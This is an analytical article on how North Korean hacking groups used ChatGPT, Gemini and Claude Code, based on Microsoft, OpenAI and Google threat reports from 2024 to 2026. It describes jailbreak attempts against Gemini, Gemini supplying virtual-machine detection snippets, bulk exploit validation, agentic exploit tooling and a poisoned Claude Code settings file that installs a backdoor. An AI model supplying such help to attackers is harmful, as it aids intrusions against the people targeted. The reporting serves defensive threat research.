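# North Korean hacking groups' use of Western AI models, as reported by Microsoft, OpenAI and Google

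## The groups, the evidence, and the February 2024 account closures

North Korea (the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) runs hacking groups that spy on foreign governments and scholars, steal cryptocurrency, and place North Korean programmers in remote jobs abroad under false names. Since February 2024, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have published reports on how these groups use Western AI products in that work. Most of the products run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and write prose and code on request. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini come up most often. The first reports described hackers getting help with routine tasks. By October 2026, Microsoft was describing groups that used AI across their operations, in *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026).

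### The groups and their names

Security companies call hacking groups "threat actors", and each company has its own names for them. Microsoft names each North Korean group with a different adjective followed by "Sleet". The security firm CrowdStrike uses "Chollima", after a winged horse of Korean legend, and Google uses letters and numbers, such as APT43.

Emerald Sleet, which many other firms call Kimsuky, spies on experts on Korea. Diamond Sleet and Onyx Sleet also spy, with more interest in defence and industry. Jade Sleet, Citrine Sleet and Sapphire Sleet target cryptocurrency to bring in money for a state under heavy sanctions. CrowdStrike's *LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA Evolves into Three Adversaries* (2026) contrasts one cryptocurrency group that makes smaller thefts at a steady rate with another that waits for very large ones and, as of January 2026, had carried out the two largest cryptocurrency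 thefts on record.

According to Microsoft's June 2025 report *Jasper Sleet*, North Korea has deployed thousands of skilled IT workers who apply for software jobs at foreign companies while posing as locals. Most of them are in North Korea, China or Russia. A worker steals, rents or invents an identity that fits the country of the job, builds a résumé and online profiles around it, and often applies through a staffing agency. An accomplice in that country, called a "facilitator", helps with the background checks and receives the company laptop. The facilitator then keeps the laptop online, sometimes in a "laptop farm" with many others, so that the worker can operate it from abroad while the employer sees a local internet address. The wages help fund the North Korean government. Some workers also steal source code and trade secrets, and some threaten to publish them unless the employer pays.

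The US government found that more than 300 American companies had unknowingly hired such workers between 2020 and 2022. In January 2025 US prosecutors charged two North Koreans and three facilitators who had reached at least 64 companies, ten of which had paid at least $866,255 in total. Some employers reported that the impostors were among their most talented staff. Microsoft tracks the scheme as Jasper Sleet and has suspended 3,000 e-mail accounts that the workers created. In The CyberWire's *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast 3.11.26* (2026), the analyst Greg Schlomer described the scheme as a loose collection of cells with no common playbook. He thought this freedom helped explain why its workers took up AI before more bureaucratic groups such as Citrine Sleet and Jade Sleet did.

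| Microsoft | Main work | Google | CrowdStrike | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald Sleet | Espionage against experts on Korea | APT43 (but see Opal Sleet) | Velvet Chollima | Kimsuky, Thallium |
| Opal Sleet | Espionage | APT43, in Microsoft's list | Velvet Chollima | Konni |
| Onyx Sleet | Espionage | APT45 | Silent Chollima | Andariel |
| Diamond Sleet | Espionage | – | Labyrinth Chollima | Lazarus |
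| Citrine Sleet | Cryptocurrency theft | UNC4736 | Labyrinth Chollima; since 2026 probably Golden Chollima | AppleJeus |
| Jade Sleet | Cryptocurrency theft | – | Labyrinth Chollima; since 2026 probably Pressure Chollima | TraderTraitor |
| Sapphire Sleet | Cryptocurrency theft | UNC1069 | Stardust Chollima | BlueNoroff |
| Jasper Sleet | Paid remote work | – | – | Storm-0287 |
| Coral Sleet | Fraudulent employment, malware | – | – | Storm-1877 |

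The companies' names for these groups only partly overlap, because each company sees different victims and servers and sorts what it sees by its own criteria. In Microsoft's public list of names, CrowdStrike's Labyrinth Chollima appears beside four separate Sleet groups and Velvet Chollima beside three. Sources differ on APT43. According to Infosecurity Europe's *What's in a Name?*, when Google's subsidiary Mandiant named that group in March 2023, analysts already knew it as Kimsuky and as Thallium, Microsoft's old name for Emerald Sleet. Yet Microsoft's list puts APT43 next to Opal Sleet. Google's findings about APT43 may therefore concern the same people as Microsoft's findings about Emerald Sleet, or only some of them.

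Security companies also redraw the boundaries between groups. In January 2026 CrowdStrike reviewed its old data and split Labyrinth Chollima into three groups, one for espionage and two for cryptocurrency. The "probably" entries in the table are based on malware that links the new names to the old ones. Microsoft and CrowdStrike published a first joint mapping of their names in June 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft, CrowdStrike Partner to Bring Clarity to Threat Actor Identities* (2025), but such a mapping needs updating whenever either company redraws its groups.

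### How the companies know

Claims that a North Korean group used AI rest on three kinds of evidence, which differ a good deal in what they can support.

Provider logs are an AI company's own records of what an account asked and what the model answered. They give the most direct view of what a hacker wanted from a model, but the company must first work out which accounts belong to hackers, and the logs cover only its own service. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported that Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters in October 2025 that investigators get "just a glimpse" of hackers' work when it is spread over several companies' models. In one case from that briefing, Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine phishing automation that they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. A group that runs a freely downloadable model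 on its own computers leaves no provider log. The logs also end with the model's answer, so the AI company seldom learns whether the hacker then pasted the text into an e-mail, rewrote it or gave up on it.

Files and servers that attackers leave exposed can show how they used AI output. In October 2024, Microsoft found a public online repository containing photographs of suspected North Korean IT workers, some of them altered with AI. It also held the workers' résumés and email accounts, instructions for identity theft, and a sheet tracking jobs done and payments received. The repository linked the AI output to the job applications it was meant for, which chat records rarely do. From the files, Microsoft concluded that the workers appeared to use a tool called Faceswap to put their own pictures on stolen documents. Such finds depend on somebody's carelessness, though, and one repository is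 not enough to establish how common a practice is. A finished picture or program also carries little trace of the requests that produced it, so investigators often cannot tell which model made it or how much a person did by hand.

Investigators sometimes infer AI use from the speed or style of a group's output. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) describes more than 100 PDF lures that Microsoft attributed to Onyx Sleet. Data inside the files showed that the group had made dozens at a time within minutes, and Microsoft judged that an AI platform was highly likely to be the source. An ordinary script can fill in a template just as fast, so the case for AI depends largely on the details specific to each target. Style is weaker evidence. According to VPN Central's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage of the attack chain*, Microsoft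 listed emoji markers in Coral Sleet's code as one of the traits consistent with AI assistance. Human programmers can use emoji too, and hackers can remove such signs. Axios reported that one scam network asked ChatGPT to take the em dashes out of its writing.

### The first case: Emerald Sleet and ChatGPT

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed the OpenAI accounts of five state-linked hacking groups. Two were Chinese, one was Iranian, one was Russian, and one, Emerald Sleet, was North Korean. Each company published its own report that day, Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024).

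At the time of the closures, Microsoft was tracking more than 300 groups, including 160 state hacking groups, by the online identities they adopt and the infrastructure they attack from. Its analysts gathered activity from infrastructure they had already tied to known groups and shared it with OpenAI, which could then look for misuse on its own platform. OpenAI terminated the accounts it identified. Neither company published the technical matches, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. A group working from servers Microsoft had never seen would also have had a good chance of escaping notice. Microsoft called the five groups a sample.

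Some readers were more troubled by the detection than by the hacking. *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools* (Schneier, 2024) argued that the companies could know about the hackers' activity only by spying on chatbot sessions. Schneier on Security's *Online Privacy and Overfishing* later recalled that others objected to the word "spying" because every cloud provider monitors its service. Microsoft's description of its method settles part of the dispute. A known server can lead to an account without anyone reading a conversation, but a person or program had to look at what the user typed to learn that they had asked about think tanks.

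Emerald Sleet was very active throughout 2023. Its members posed as universities and non-governmental organisations in spear-phishing emails, which are deceptive messages written for a particular person, to prominent experts on North Korea. Often they wanted only a reply giving the expert's opinion on foreign policy towards North Korea. This kind of operation depends on convincing messages in good English, which language models write well.

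Microsoft sorted the group's requests into four categories:

- Reconnaissance: finding think tanks, government bodies and experts concerned with defence or with North Korea's nuclear weapons programme.
- Vulnerability research: understanding software flaws that were already public.
- Basic scripting: small programming jobs, such as detecting certain user events on a computer, and help with web technologies.
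- Social engineering: drafting text that would likely serve in spear-phishing messages to regional experts.

Microsoft's "likely" in the last category reflects a limit of the chat records, which did not show whether the drafts were sent. OpenAI similarly wrote of content that "could be used" in phishing. Neither company matched a draft to a message that an expert had received.

Microsoft took these categories from a list of nine types of LLM misuse that it proposed for the public catalogues of attack techniques maintained by the research organisation MITRE. The list also has entries for refining malicious payloads, evading detection and bypassing security features, but Microsoft placed Emerald Sleet under none of these. The Record's *OpenAI shuts down accounts linked to 5 nation-state hacking groups* described both the North Korean and Iranian groups as seeking code to evade detection, but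 in Microsoft's account only the Iranian group did so.

Of the four, vulnerability research is the one for which Microsoft gave a specific example. Emerald Sleet had asked about Follina, a flaw in the Microsoft Support Diagnostic Tool, a troubleshooting component of Windows. The public catalogue of known software flaws lists it as CVE-2022-30190, an entry from 2022. Security advisories and technical blogs already described Follina, so a competent hacker would have reached the same understanding without a model after some more reading. A model could provide much the same facts sooner and in one place, and answer follow-up questions. That help has some value because many organisations are slow to update their computers, and an old flaw still works on the ones they have neglected. Neither company reported whether Emerald Sleet ever used Follina after asking about it.

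### The verdicts of 2024

Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had not yet seen "particularly novel or unique" techniques result from the hackers' use of AI, and that their research had found no significant attacks using the models they monitored closely. OpenAI said its models offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious tasks beyond what hackers could already do with public tools that don't use AI. It had reached the same conclusion earlier, when it tested GPT-4, then its leading model, with outside security experts.

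Both firms had reason to welcome a mild finding, since OpenAI sold the models and Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. But the requests they described support it. Emerald Sleet asked for little that it couldn't have got from a search engine, a programming forum and a fluent writer of English. The finding covers only GPT-4 and earlier models, used by people who were still trying them out. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, said of a later OpenAI report that such publications open only a "brief window", partly because the models of a year before had not been good enough for the uses it described. In October 2026, Microsoft ranked Emerald Sleet's use of AI as "expanding", one step above the experimental stage.

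Few specialists expressed surprise in February 2024. "Of course bad actors are using large-language models," Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security company Tenable, said in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use generative AI* (Bajak, 2024). The same article also quoted Gary McGraw, a computer security veteran, who asked why Microsoft was selling defensive tools for a problem it was helping to create instead of making the models more secure. Edward Amoroso of New York University said the threat might not look immediate, but he expected language models to become "one of the most powerful weapons in every nation-state military's offense". North Korean diplomats did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *Microsoft says hackers from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran using its OpenAI tools* in the South China Morning Post.

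### The rules for closing accounts

Microsoft published principles for such cases at the same time. When Microsoft finds that a hacking group it tracks is using its AI services, it will disable the accounts, end the service or limit access. When it finds the group on another company's service, it will notify that company and share the relevant data, so that the company can check the finding and act under its own policies. Microsoft also promised regular exchanges with others in the industry and public reports on its findings. OpenAI made similar commitments, and added that its investigators use its own models to pursue leads and that it would use what it learned to improve its safeguards. The promise to notify other providers matters most for the evidence, because each company's logs cover only its own service and sharing data partly fills that gap.

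The ban applies to the user, whatever the request. Tom Burt, then Microsoft's vice-president for customer security, told Reuters that the company did not want identified hackers to have the technology, "independent of whether there's any violation of the law" or of the terms of service. The rule suits a group like Emerald Sleet because a list of think tanks or an explanation of Follina is harmless in a student's hands, and a filter that checked only the wording of each question would have little reason to refuse.

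Enforcement also depends on knowing who the user is, and a hacker who loses one account can try to open another under a new name. OpenAI conceded in the same post that it would not be able to stop every instance of misuse. In 2025 and 2026, it banned more accounts with suspected North Korean links.

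## Google's reports on North Korean use of Gemini, 2025–2026

Google published its first detailed account of state hackers' use of Gemini in January 2025, almost a year after Microsoft and OpenAI closed Emerald Sleet's accounts. The report, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, came from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the part of the company that tracks hackers, and covered nine North Korean groups. GTIG has since published regular updates under the title *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*.

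### Nine groups and their questions

GTIG began with hacking groups it already knew, as Microsoft had in 2024, and matched their technical signals and infrastructure to activity on Google's services. Analysts, with some help from an LLM, then reviewed the prompts those groups had typed into the Gemini web application. The results therefore left out groups GTIG had not identified and any software that sent requests to Gemini outside the web application.

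GTIG found state hackers from more than 20 countries using Gemini, including nine North Korean groups, more than 20 Chinese, more than ten Iranian and three Russian. These counts don't measure how much each group used it. Iranian groups were the heaviest users, although China had more groups. GTIG gave no number of prompts for North Korea, so the nine groups may have used Gemini every day or only occasionally.

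Much of the North Korean research concerned possible targets. The groups asked about companies in 11 sectors and 13 countries, the US and South Korean militaries, and German defence organisations. Some questions were about organisations that the same group also tried to attack with phishing and malware, in campaigns that Google detected and disrupted. This links a group's questions to its real operations, a link that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had established for Emerald Sleet. GTIG did not say whether the questions came before or after the attacks, so it is unclear whether Gemini helped anyone choose or study a victim.

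The groups also asked about the locations and security of South Korea's nuclear power plants, and for recent news about them. Other questions were about cryptocurrency, the networks that run industrial equipment, famous cyberattacks, and the cyber forces of foreign militaries.

One North Korean group asked Gemini for cover letters and proposals to match job descriptions, average salaries for particular jobs, and information about jobs on LinkedIn. Google's Threat Intelligence Group acknowledged that any job seeker might make the same requests, but linked them to North Korea's IT worker scheme because it knew which group had made them.

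GTIG had also seen North Koreans using other companies' AI tools. IT workers had accounts with Monica and Ahrefs, which GTIG described as writing assistants that could make up for weak English. They also had accounts with Data Annotation Tech, a company that hires people to train AI models. Members of APT43, the espionage group that overlaps with Emerald Sleet, had visited several chatbots and image generators, including some that make realistic portraits. GTIG could not tell why they visited these tools, but suggested rapport-building emails, lures and scripts as possible uses.

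### What Gemini gave them

GTIG also described some of Gemini's replies. On the nuclear plants, Gemini gave public facts that an online search would easily have turned up.

Requests for code had mixed results. One group wanted a program to record from a webcam. Gemini wrote several versions, but the group kept asking, and GTIG thought the group might have been frustrated with the answers. Another group wanted code to detect whether a program was running in a virtual machine, a simulated computer in which analysts can open suspicious files safely. Malware that detects such a machine can stay inactive until the analysts stop examining it. Gemini supplied snippets that made simple checks.

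Openly malicious requests were less successful. Hackers from several countries asked for help attacking Google's products, for instance with Gmail phishing or a program to steal data from the Chrome browser, and GTIG reported that all these attempts failed. Some hackers pasted in "jailbreaks", publicly available prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules, but Gemini still refused. One group gave up its session when it could not get a tool for flooding websites with traffic. GTIG did not say which country that group worked for.

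GTIG, which was assessing Google's own product, concluded that Gemini's safeguards had restricted content that would have made the hackers more capable. The virtual-machine snippets fit this conclusion poorly, since even a crude check can be a working part of malware. But they helped only a little, because a competent programmer could have written them without much trouble.

### "Not yet the game-changer"

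GTIG's overall conclusion was similar to those of Microsoft and OpenAI in 2024. GTIG found that AI was useful to hackers but "not yet the game-changer" it was sometimes made out to be. Hackers were doing routine work faster, but GTIG saw no sign that they were developing new capabilities.

GTIG compared AI's role for skilled hackers to that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike. Metasploit is a public collection of ready-made attack code, and Cobalt Strike is a commercial product for controlling other people's computers. Security professionals use both to test their clients' defences, but criminals also use them to break in. GTIG expected AI to help less skilled hackers learn existing techniques and build tools sooner.

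The comparison with attack toolkits is less reassuring than it may sound, because those toolkits matter mainly for saving work and putting known methods within reach of more people. A tool that did the same for research, writing and programming could cause a good deal of harm without producing any new techniques. GTIG wrote that AI let hackers "move faster and at higher volume", and its later North Korean cases differ from the early ones most in volume.

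### Cryptocurrency thieves

On 5 November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported a new phase in which hackers deployed malware that queries a language model while it runs. GTIG listed four such programs and linked none of them to North Korea. In the clearest case from a live operation, the Russian group APT28 used such malware against Ukraine.

The North Korean cases were more conventional. The most detailed one involved UNC1069, a group that steals cryptocurrency and is also called MASAN or, by Microsoft, Sapphire Sleet. The group asked Gemini about cryptocurrency concepts and about where wallet applications store their data on a user's computer. An intruder can use those locations to find the files worth copying.

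UNC1069 also had Gemini write messages for its targets. Some were in Spanish, giving work-related excuses and asking to reschedule meetings. Even in routine correspondence like this, a clumsy reply can expose a hacker posing as a business contact. GTIG saw the Spanish messages as a way around the language barrier that would otherwise limit whom the group could approach.

According to GTIG, UNC1069 also "attempted" to get Gemini to produce code for stealing cryptocurrency and fake software-update instructions that would trick people into giving up their login details. GTIG disabled the account but did not say how Gemini responded.

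In January, GTIG had mostly combined the topics that nine groups had asked Gemini about. In the UNC1069 case, it described one group's activity from background research, through conversation with the victim, to the attempted theft. GTIG still classed the group's use of Gemini as a productivity gain. Its description supports that, because an experienced thief who spoke Spanish could have done the same work without Gemini.

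UNC1069 also used deepfake images and videos of people in the cryptocurrency industry to direct targets to a fake Zoom component. The download installed BIGMACHO, a backdoor that gives an attacker hidden access to a computer. GTIG described the deepfakes separately from the group's use of Gemini and did not name the tool that made them.

UNC4899, or PUKCHONG, is a North Korean group that GTIG knows for supply-chain attacks, in which hackers compromise a supplier to reach its customers. The group used Gemini to develop code, research exploits and improve its tools. GTIG inferred from the group's questions that it was probably preparing to attack modern browsers and edge devices (the routers and firewalls between a company's network and the internet). GTIG presented the case as an attempt to develop novel capabilities, but it reported no finished exploit. GTIG disabled these accounts too.

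### Profiles for fake recruiters

Google Threat Intelligence Group's update of 12 February 2026, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, reported that the North Korean group UNC2970 used Gemini to gather public information and profile valuable targets. UNC2970 targets the defence industry and often poses as corporate recruiters. It looked up major cybersecurity and defence companies, the technical jobs in them, and what those jobs paid.

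A year earlier, a North Korean group had asked about salaries in order to apply for jobs. UNC2970 needed similar facts to pose as a recruiter. The right job title and a believable salary make such an approach more convincing, and knowing who does what in a company helps a hacker pick an employee with useful access. GTIG said this activity blurs the line between ordinary professional research and preparation for an attack.

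GTIG did not report that UNC2970 approached anyone it had profiled. In the same update, GTIG reported that UNC6418, a group it had not tied to any country, used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of them. Without a similar link to a victim, the UNC2970 case shows preparation by a group with a record of such attacks. GTIG disabled the assets that UNC2970 had used.

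By then, GTIG was calling language models "essential tools" for state-backed hackers in technical research, targeting and writing lures. But it also wrote that it had not yet seen state groups achieve breakthrough capabilities that would fundamentally change the threat. The two findings are compatible, because a tool can become essential without doing anything new.

### APT45's thousands of prompts

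GTIG made its strongest claim about North Korea in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May. GTIG had seen APT45, the espionage group that Microsoft calls Onyx Sleet, use thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse different CVEs (catalogued software flaws) and validate "proof-of-concept" exploits, which are sample code showing how an attacker could use a flaw. Researchers often publish such code, but it may be unreliable or work only on certain versions of a program, so an attacker has to check it and often repair it.

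APT45 appeared to be working through software flaws in bulk, whereas Emerald Sleet had asked ChatGPT about a single well-known flaw, Follina. GTIG described APT45's prompting as recursive, which suggests that earlier answers fed into later requests, and took the pattern as a clear sign of automation. According to GTIG, this work gave APT45 a stronger collection of exploits that would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance".

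GTIG published little evidence for a claim of this size. It did not name the model APT45 used, though Gemini is the most likely candidate because Google can see prompts sent to its own service. It also did not identify any victims, specific flaws or resulting exploits, and it gave no dates or success rate. The "thousands" of prompts could have come from a script running for an afternoon or a team working for months.

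The amount of labour the prompts saved depends on how many flaws they covered, which GTIG did not say. If a person needed an hour to study each flaw and test its sample exploit, 2,000 flaws would take about a working year. A state hacking group could find the staff for that, though it might prefer to use them elsewhere. But the prompts were repetitive, and many may have dealt with the same few flaws.

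"Impractical" is therefore a judgement by analysts who saw the prompts, and outsiders cannot check it. It is plausible, because catalogued flaws are public and sorting through a great many of them is tedious work that suits a language model. GTIG did not write that APT45 had found unknown flaws or could now enter systems that had been beyond its reach. As with Follina, a larger collection is mainly a risk to organisations that are slow to update.

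In the same passage, GTIG wrote that hackers were trying out agent tools such as OpenClaw together with deliberately vulnerable test systems, probably to make exploits more reliable before using them. An AI agent can run code and react to the result, so it could do more of the testing than a chatbot. GTIG attributed this to "actors" without saying whether they included APT45.

The May update is better known for a finding with no reported connection to North Korea. For the first time, GTIG identified an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, that it believed hackers had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular administration tool, though the attacker still needed a valid password. GTIG attributed it to criminals who planned to use it on many targets at once. It did not believe they had used Gemini, but inferred from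 the style of the code, including its textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score, that they had used another model.

### Agents, and the victims' own assistants

GTIG's next update, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 8 September, described hackers' move from chatbots to agents. They had "moved beyond simple prompt-based LLM interactions", according to a passage quoted by Gizmodo. CyberInsider described a case in which a financially motivated hacker took under six hours to build and launch a large operation to steal login details, using a system of several agents. GTIG usually uses "financially motivated" for criminals, and the label alone does not link the hacker to North Korea.

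The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 16 November went further, with the subtitle "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Much of the coverage concerned "exploit_agent", a system that GTIG found on an exposed server. Its operators had configured it to compare software before and after a security fix, identify the flaw the fix had repaired, and write and launch an exploit without human direction. Accounts differ on whether the system had actually done this. Cornelißen (2026), in *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration*, reported that Google called it the first observed case of attackers finding and exploiting flaws with no human involved. EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026) reported that GTIG was describing what the system was configured to do, not activity GTIG had verified. Neither account ties the system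 to North Korea. Its configuration contained comments in Russian, and GTIG did not attribute it to any group.

The North Korean case in the November update involved a suspected cluster that GTIG calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026) reports that this is a new name for UNC1069, the group that had asked Gemini for excuses in Spanish a year earlier. Reddy's *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (2026) reports that GTIG linked the cluster to multiple intrusions at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe.

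The attacks began with fake recruiters on job sites. Google considered their profile pictures recognisably AI-generated, Cornelißen wrote. The recruiters sent people to imitation video-call pages that appeared to malfunction and offered a diagnostic script as a fix. Running the script gave the attackers access. GTIG judged that an LLM had probably written the code the script launched, EconoTimes reported.

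Next, the attackers moved into the victims' internal code repositories, where programmers store shared code, and altered a settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant. When a programmer opened the project and started Claude Code, it automatically downloaded a backdoor called SOMBERMEME. The attackers also named their access keys for the code-hosting site GitHub after Microsoft's assistant Copilot to make the keys less noticeable.

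Cornelißen explained that Claude Code lets a project's settings file run commands at certain moments, such as the start of a session, and that teams are meant to share the file so that everybody has the same setup. Anyone who can change the file can therefore run a command on a colleague's computer. This meant the attackers did not need a flaw in Claude Code. They did not have to trick the model either, because the command comes from the settings file.

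The evidence that the hackers themselves used AI in this case is the look of the pictures and GTIG's assessment of the code. Bureau of AI noted that nobody had reported which tool they used for the deception. The altered settings file is firmer evidence, but it shows that Claude Code served as a delivery route, and another program that ran commands from a shared project file could have done the same. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) summed up the update as showing Chinese and North Korean hackers using AI platforms to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks, though in MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's case the AI platform involved in the spreading belonged to the victim.

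GTIG usually disables the account of a hacker who uses Gemini, but an AI company can do less in this case because the people running Claude Code were legitimate users. Cornelißen advised programming teams to review changes to an assistant's settings as they would changes to code, and to check most carefully any command that downloads or runs something.

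## OpenAI's reports on ChatGPT accounts linked to North Korea, 2025–2026

After closing Emerald Sleet's accounts in February 2024, OpenAI continued to report the networks it banned, more than 40 by October 2025. Three of its 2025 reports describe accounts with possible North Korean links. OpenAI mostly wrote that these accounts behaved like a known group or scheme, whereas Google had usually named the group behind a Gemini account. The evidence tying OpenAI's cases to North Korea therefore varies in strength.

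### February 2025: intrusion tools and an exposed download address

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes a small cluster of accounts that the company found after a tip from an industry partner. Some accounts used methods consistent with those of Emerald Sleet (Kimsuky). Others were "potentially related" to a hacker whom "a credible source" had linked to Sapphire Sleet (APT38). This second attribution is weaker because the accounts' link to the hacker and the hacker's link to the group are both uncertain. OpenAI named neither the partner nor the source.

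Most of the requests concerned programming. The users wanted help with publicly available code that could guess passwords for Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. They researched open-source remote administration tools, which both IT departments and intruders use to control computers. They also asked about flaws in various applications, ways to disguise malicious code, and phishing aimed at cryptocurrency investors and traders. OpenAI considered this mixture of hacking and money-making typical of North Korean groups.

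OpenAI classified the requests using Microsoft's list of LLM misuse types. It placed some requests under evading detection and refining malicious payloads, two categories that Microsoft had not applied to Emerald Sleet in 2024. This suggests the users wanted help with work closer to the attack. But OpenAI reported the accounts of two suspected groups together and did not say which group had made which requests, so Emerald Sleet's habits may not have changed.

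While using ChatGPT to debug a method for making programs start automatically on Macs, one user revealed web addresses hosting downloadable programs that security companies apparently did not know about. OpenAI removed identifying details from the addresses and submitted them to an online scanning service used by the security industry, and several companies' products now reliably detect the programs. This probably set the hackers back more than the ban did, because once antivirus products recognise a piece of malware, its makers have to change it before they can rely on it again. OpenAI did not report whether the programs had infected anyone.

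OpenAI judged that the requests relied mainly on public information, and that its models' replies either offered no novel capability or were refusals. It did not say how many were refusals.

### Job applicants, from February to June 2025

The February report also covered dozens of accounts whose behaviour matched what Microsoft and Google had published about the IT worker scheme. The users had ChatGPT write résumés and cover letters for invented applicants, often to fit a particular job listing. They also invented referees. They wrote social media posts to recruit facilitators, including people willing to lend their identities for background checks. OpenAI found some of this material on LinkedIn.

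The supposed applicants also used ChatGPT during interviews to answer technical and personal questions, although OpenAI did not see them use its speech tools. Those who appeared to have been hired then used it to write code and messages to colleagues. They also asked it for excuses for avoiding video calls, working odd hours, or logging in from a country where they were not supposed to be.

In June 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described a more organised version of this work. In the earlier campaigns, users had created each false applicant by hand, but now some of them were trying to automate the résumés. Their scripts looped through a process that combined a job description, a list of skills and an invented person's profile to generate a matching work history, education and references. The same users asked how to build tools to track their applications. OpenAI did not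 describe the other steps as automated. People still brought coding assignments and live interview questions to ChatGPT, and asked it how to make a company laptop appear to be in the right country. They also researched ways to feed video into live meetings, which could defeat an identity check that relies on seeing the applicant.

OpenAI distinguished "core operators" from probable contractors. The core operators ran the résumé scripts and wrote advertisements to recruit contractors in different parts of the world. The probable contractors used ChatGPT to complete job applications and to write to the core operators about their pay and the false identities they would use. Some evidence suggested that people in Africa were posing as applicants. Others may have operated equipment inside the United States.

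OpenAI wrote that it could not determine the users' locations or nationalities. It linked them to North Korea because they behaved like participants in a scheme that others had already attributed to the country. This resemblance is limited evidence, since any fraudster who wants a remote salary could use false résumés and a borrowed laptop. A contractor filling in application forms in Africa may also be working for North Korea without knowing it, so even a confirmed location would not show who ran the operation.

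OpenAI said it could not assess how successful the campaigns had been, and it gave no figures for jobs or wages. It said the operators had probably used AI at every step, which exposed the whole process to its investigators. OpenAI shared the findings with other companies and the authorities.

For *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams* (2025), Okta, which sells software for managing logins, studied the online services used by people whom US authorities and trusted third parties had identified as North Korean agents. It therefore did not have to guess users' allegiance from the content of their requests. Okta found that generative AI played an "integral role" in getting the agents remote technical jobs, and that they also used it to hold several jobs at once.

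### October 2025: strong clues and no attribution

OpenAI's October 2025 report, titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* like the one in June, described a cluster of accounts whose users wrote mainly in Korean. The users wanted help with malware and with command-and-control servers, which hackers use to send instructions to infected computers. They also worked on extracting saved passwords from browsers, built fake "I am not a robot" pages, and drafted phishing emails in Korean. The drafts often concerned cryptocurrency and imitated messages from government bodies or financial companies.

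Each account appeared to keep to one task, such as converting Chrome extensions to work in Apple's Safari or setting up private network connections on Windows servers. Many of the accounts were active within the same short periods. This pattern would fit a team that divided the work, or a smaller group that spread its questions over many accounts so that no single account's history showed the whole project. Many of the requests, taken alone, could have come from an ordinary software developer.

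Several clues pointed to North Korea, some more strongly than others. Language alone would make a South Korean the more likely author, because both Koreas speak Korean and South Korea has far more ChatGPT users. The users' working hours fitted UTC+8, which covers China, where some of North Korea's IT workers live, and UTC+9, the time zone of both Koreas. Those hours would suit a North Korean team at home or in China, but they would suit a programmer in Seoul equally well.

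The strongest clue was an overlap with research by the security company Trellix, since a match with a known espionage campaign narrows the list of suspects much more than a language or time zone does. According to OpenAI, Trellix had linked similar activity to spear-phishing against diplomatic missions in South Korea, to the XenoRAT malware, and to the use of GitHub for command and control. The ChatGPT users had also experimented with GitHub functions.

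The strength of the match between the ChatGPT accounts and the campaigns Trellix described is hard to judge because OpenAI did not publish the technical details. OpenAI included the Korean language, the working hours and the subjects of the requests in that match, so treating language and hours as separate evidence would count them twice. OpenAI did not find evidence that its models had produced the malware used in the campaigns. The same people may have been behind the accounts and the campaigns, or two teams may have shared methods.

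OpenAI concluded that the overlap was consistent with what the security industry knows about North Korean hackers, but said it was "not able to independently make an attribution". It also said it blocks access to its services from North Korea. Users there have to connect through another country or otherwise disguise their location, so investigators lack the most obvious clue, a North Korean internet address.

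In the same report, OpenAI gave firmer evidence about a cluster of Chinese-language accounts it had banned. The accounts overlapped with hacking groups known to other security companies, and at least one was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which connects that account to a specific attack. OpenAI reported no such match for the Korean-language accounts, so their link to North Korea is probable at best.

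OpenAI disabled all the accounts despite the missing attribution, because the evidence of malicious use was enough for a ban. It also shared technical indicators with its partners. It found no evidence that its models had given the users "novel capabilities beyond what is already publicly available".

### No North Korean case in the 2026 reports

OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), lists cases of scams, covert propaganda and suspicious approaches to American officials. They mostly involve Cambodia, China and Russia, and none is North Korean. The June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers two clusters of accounts, both probably Chinese. In August, OpenAI reported on a Russian campaign in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The October report covered Russian and Iranian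 propaganda, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

This is poor evidence that North Korean hackers had stopped using ChatGPT. OpenAI publishes only some of its cases, and its 2026 reports were largely about propaganda, whereas North Korean groups had used ChatGPT for other purposes. In October, the same month as OpenAI's report, Microsoft wrote that North Korean groups were expanding their use of AI. Some may have moved to other companies' models or become harder for OpenAI to recognise.

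### When AI replaces a missing skill

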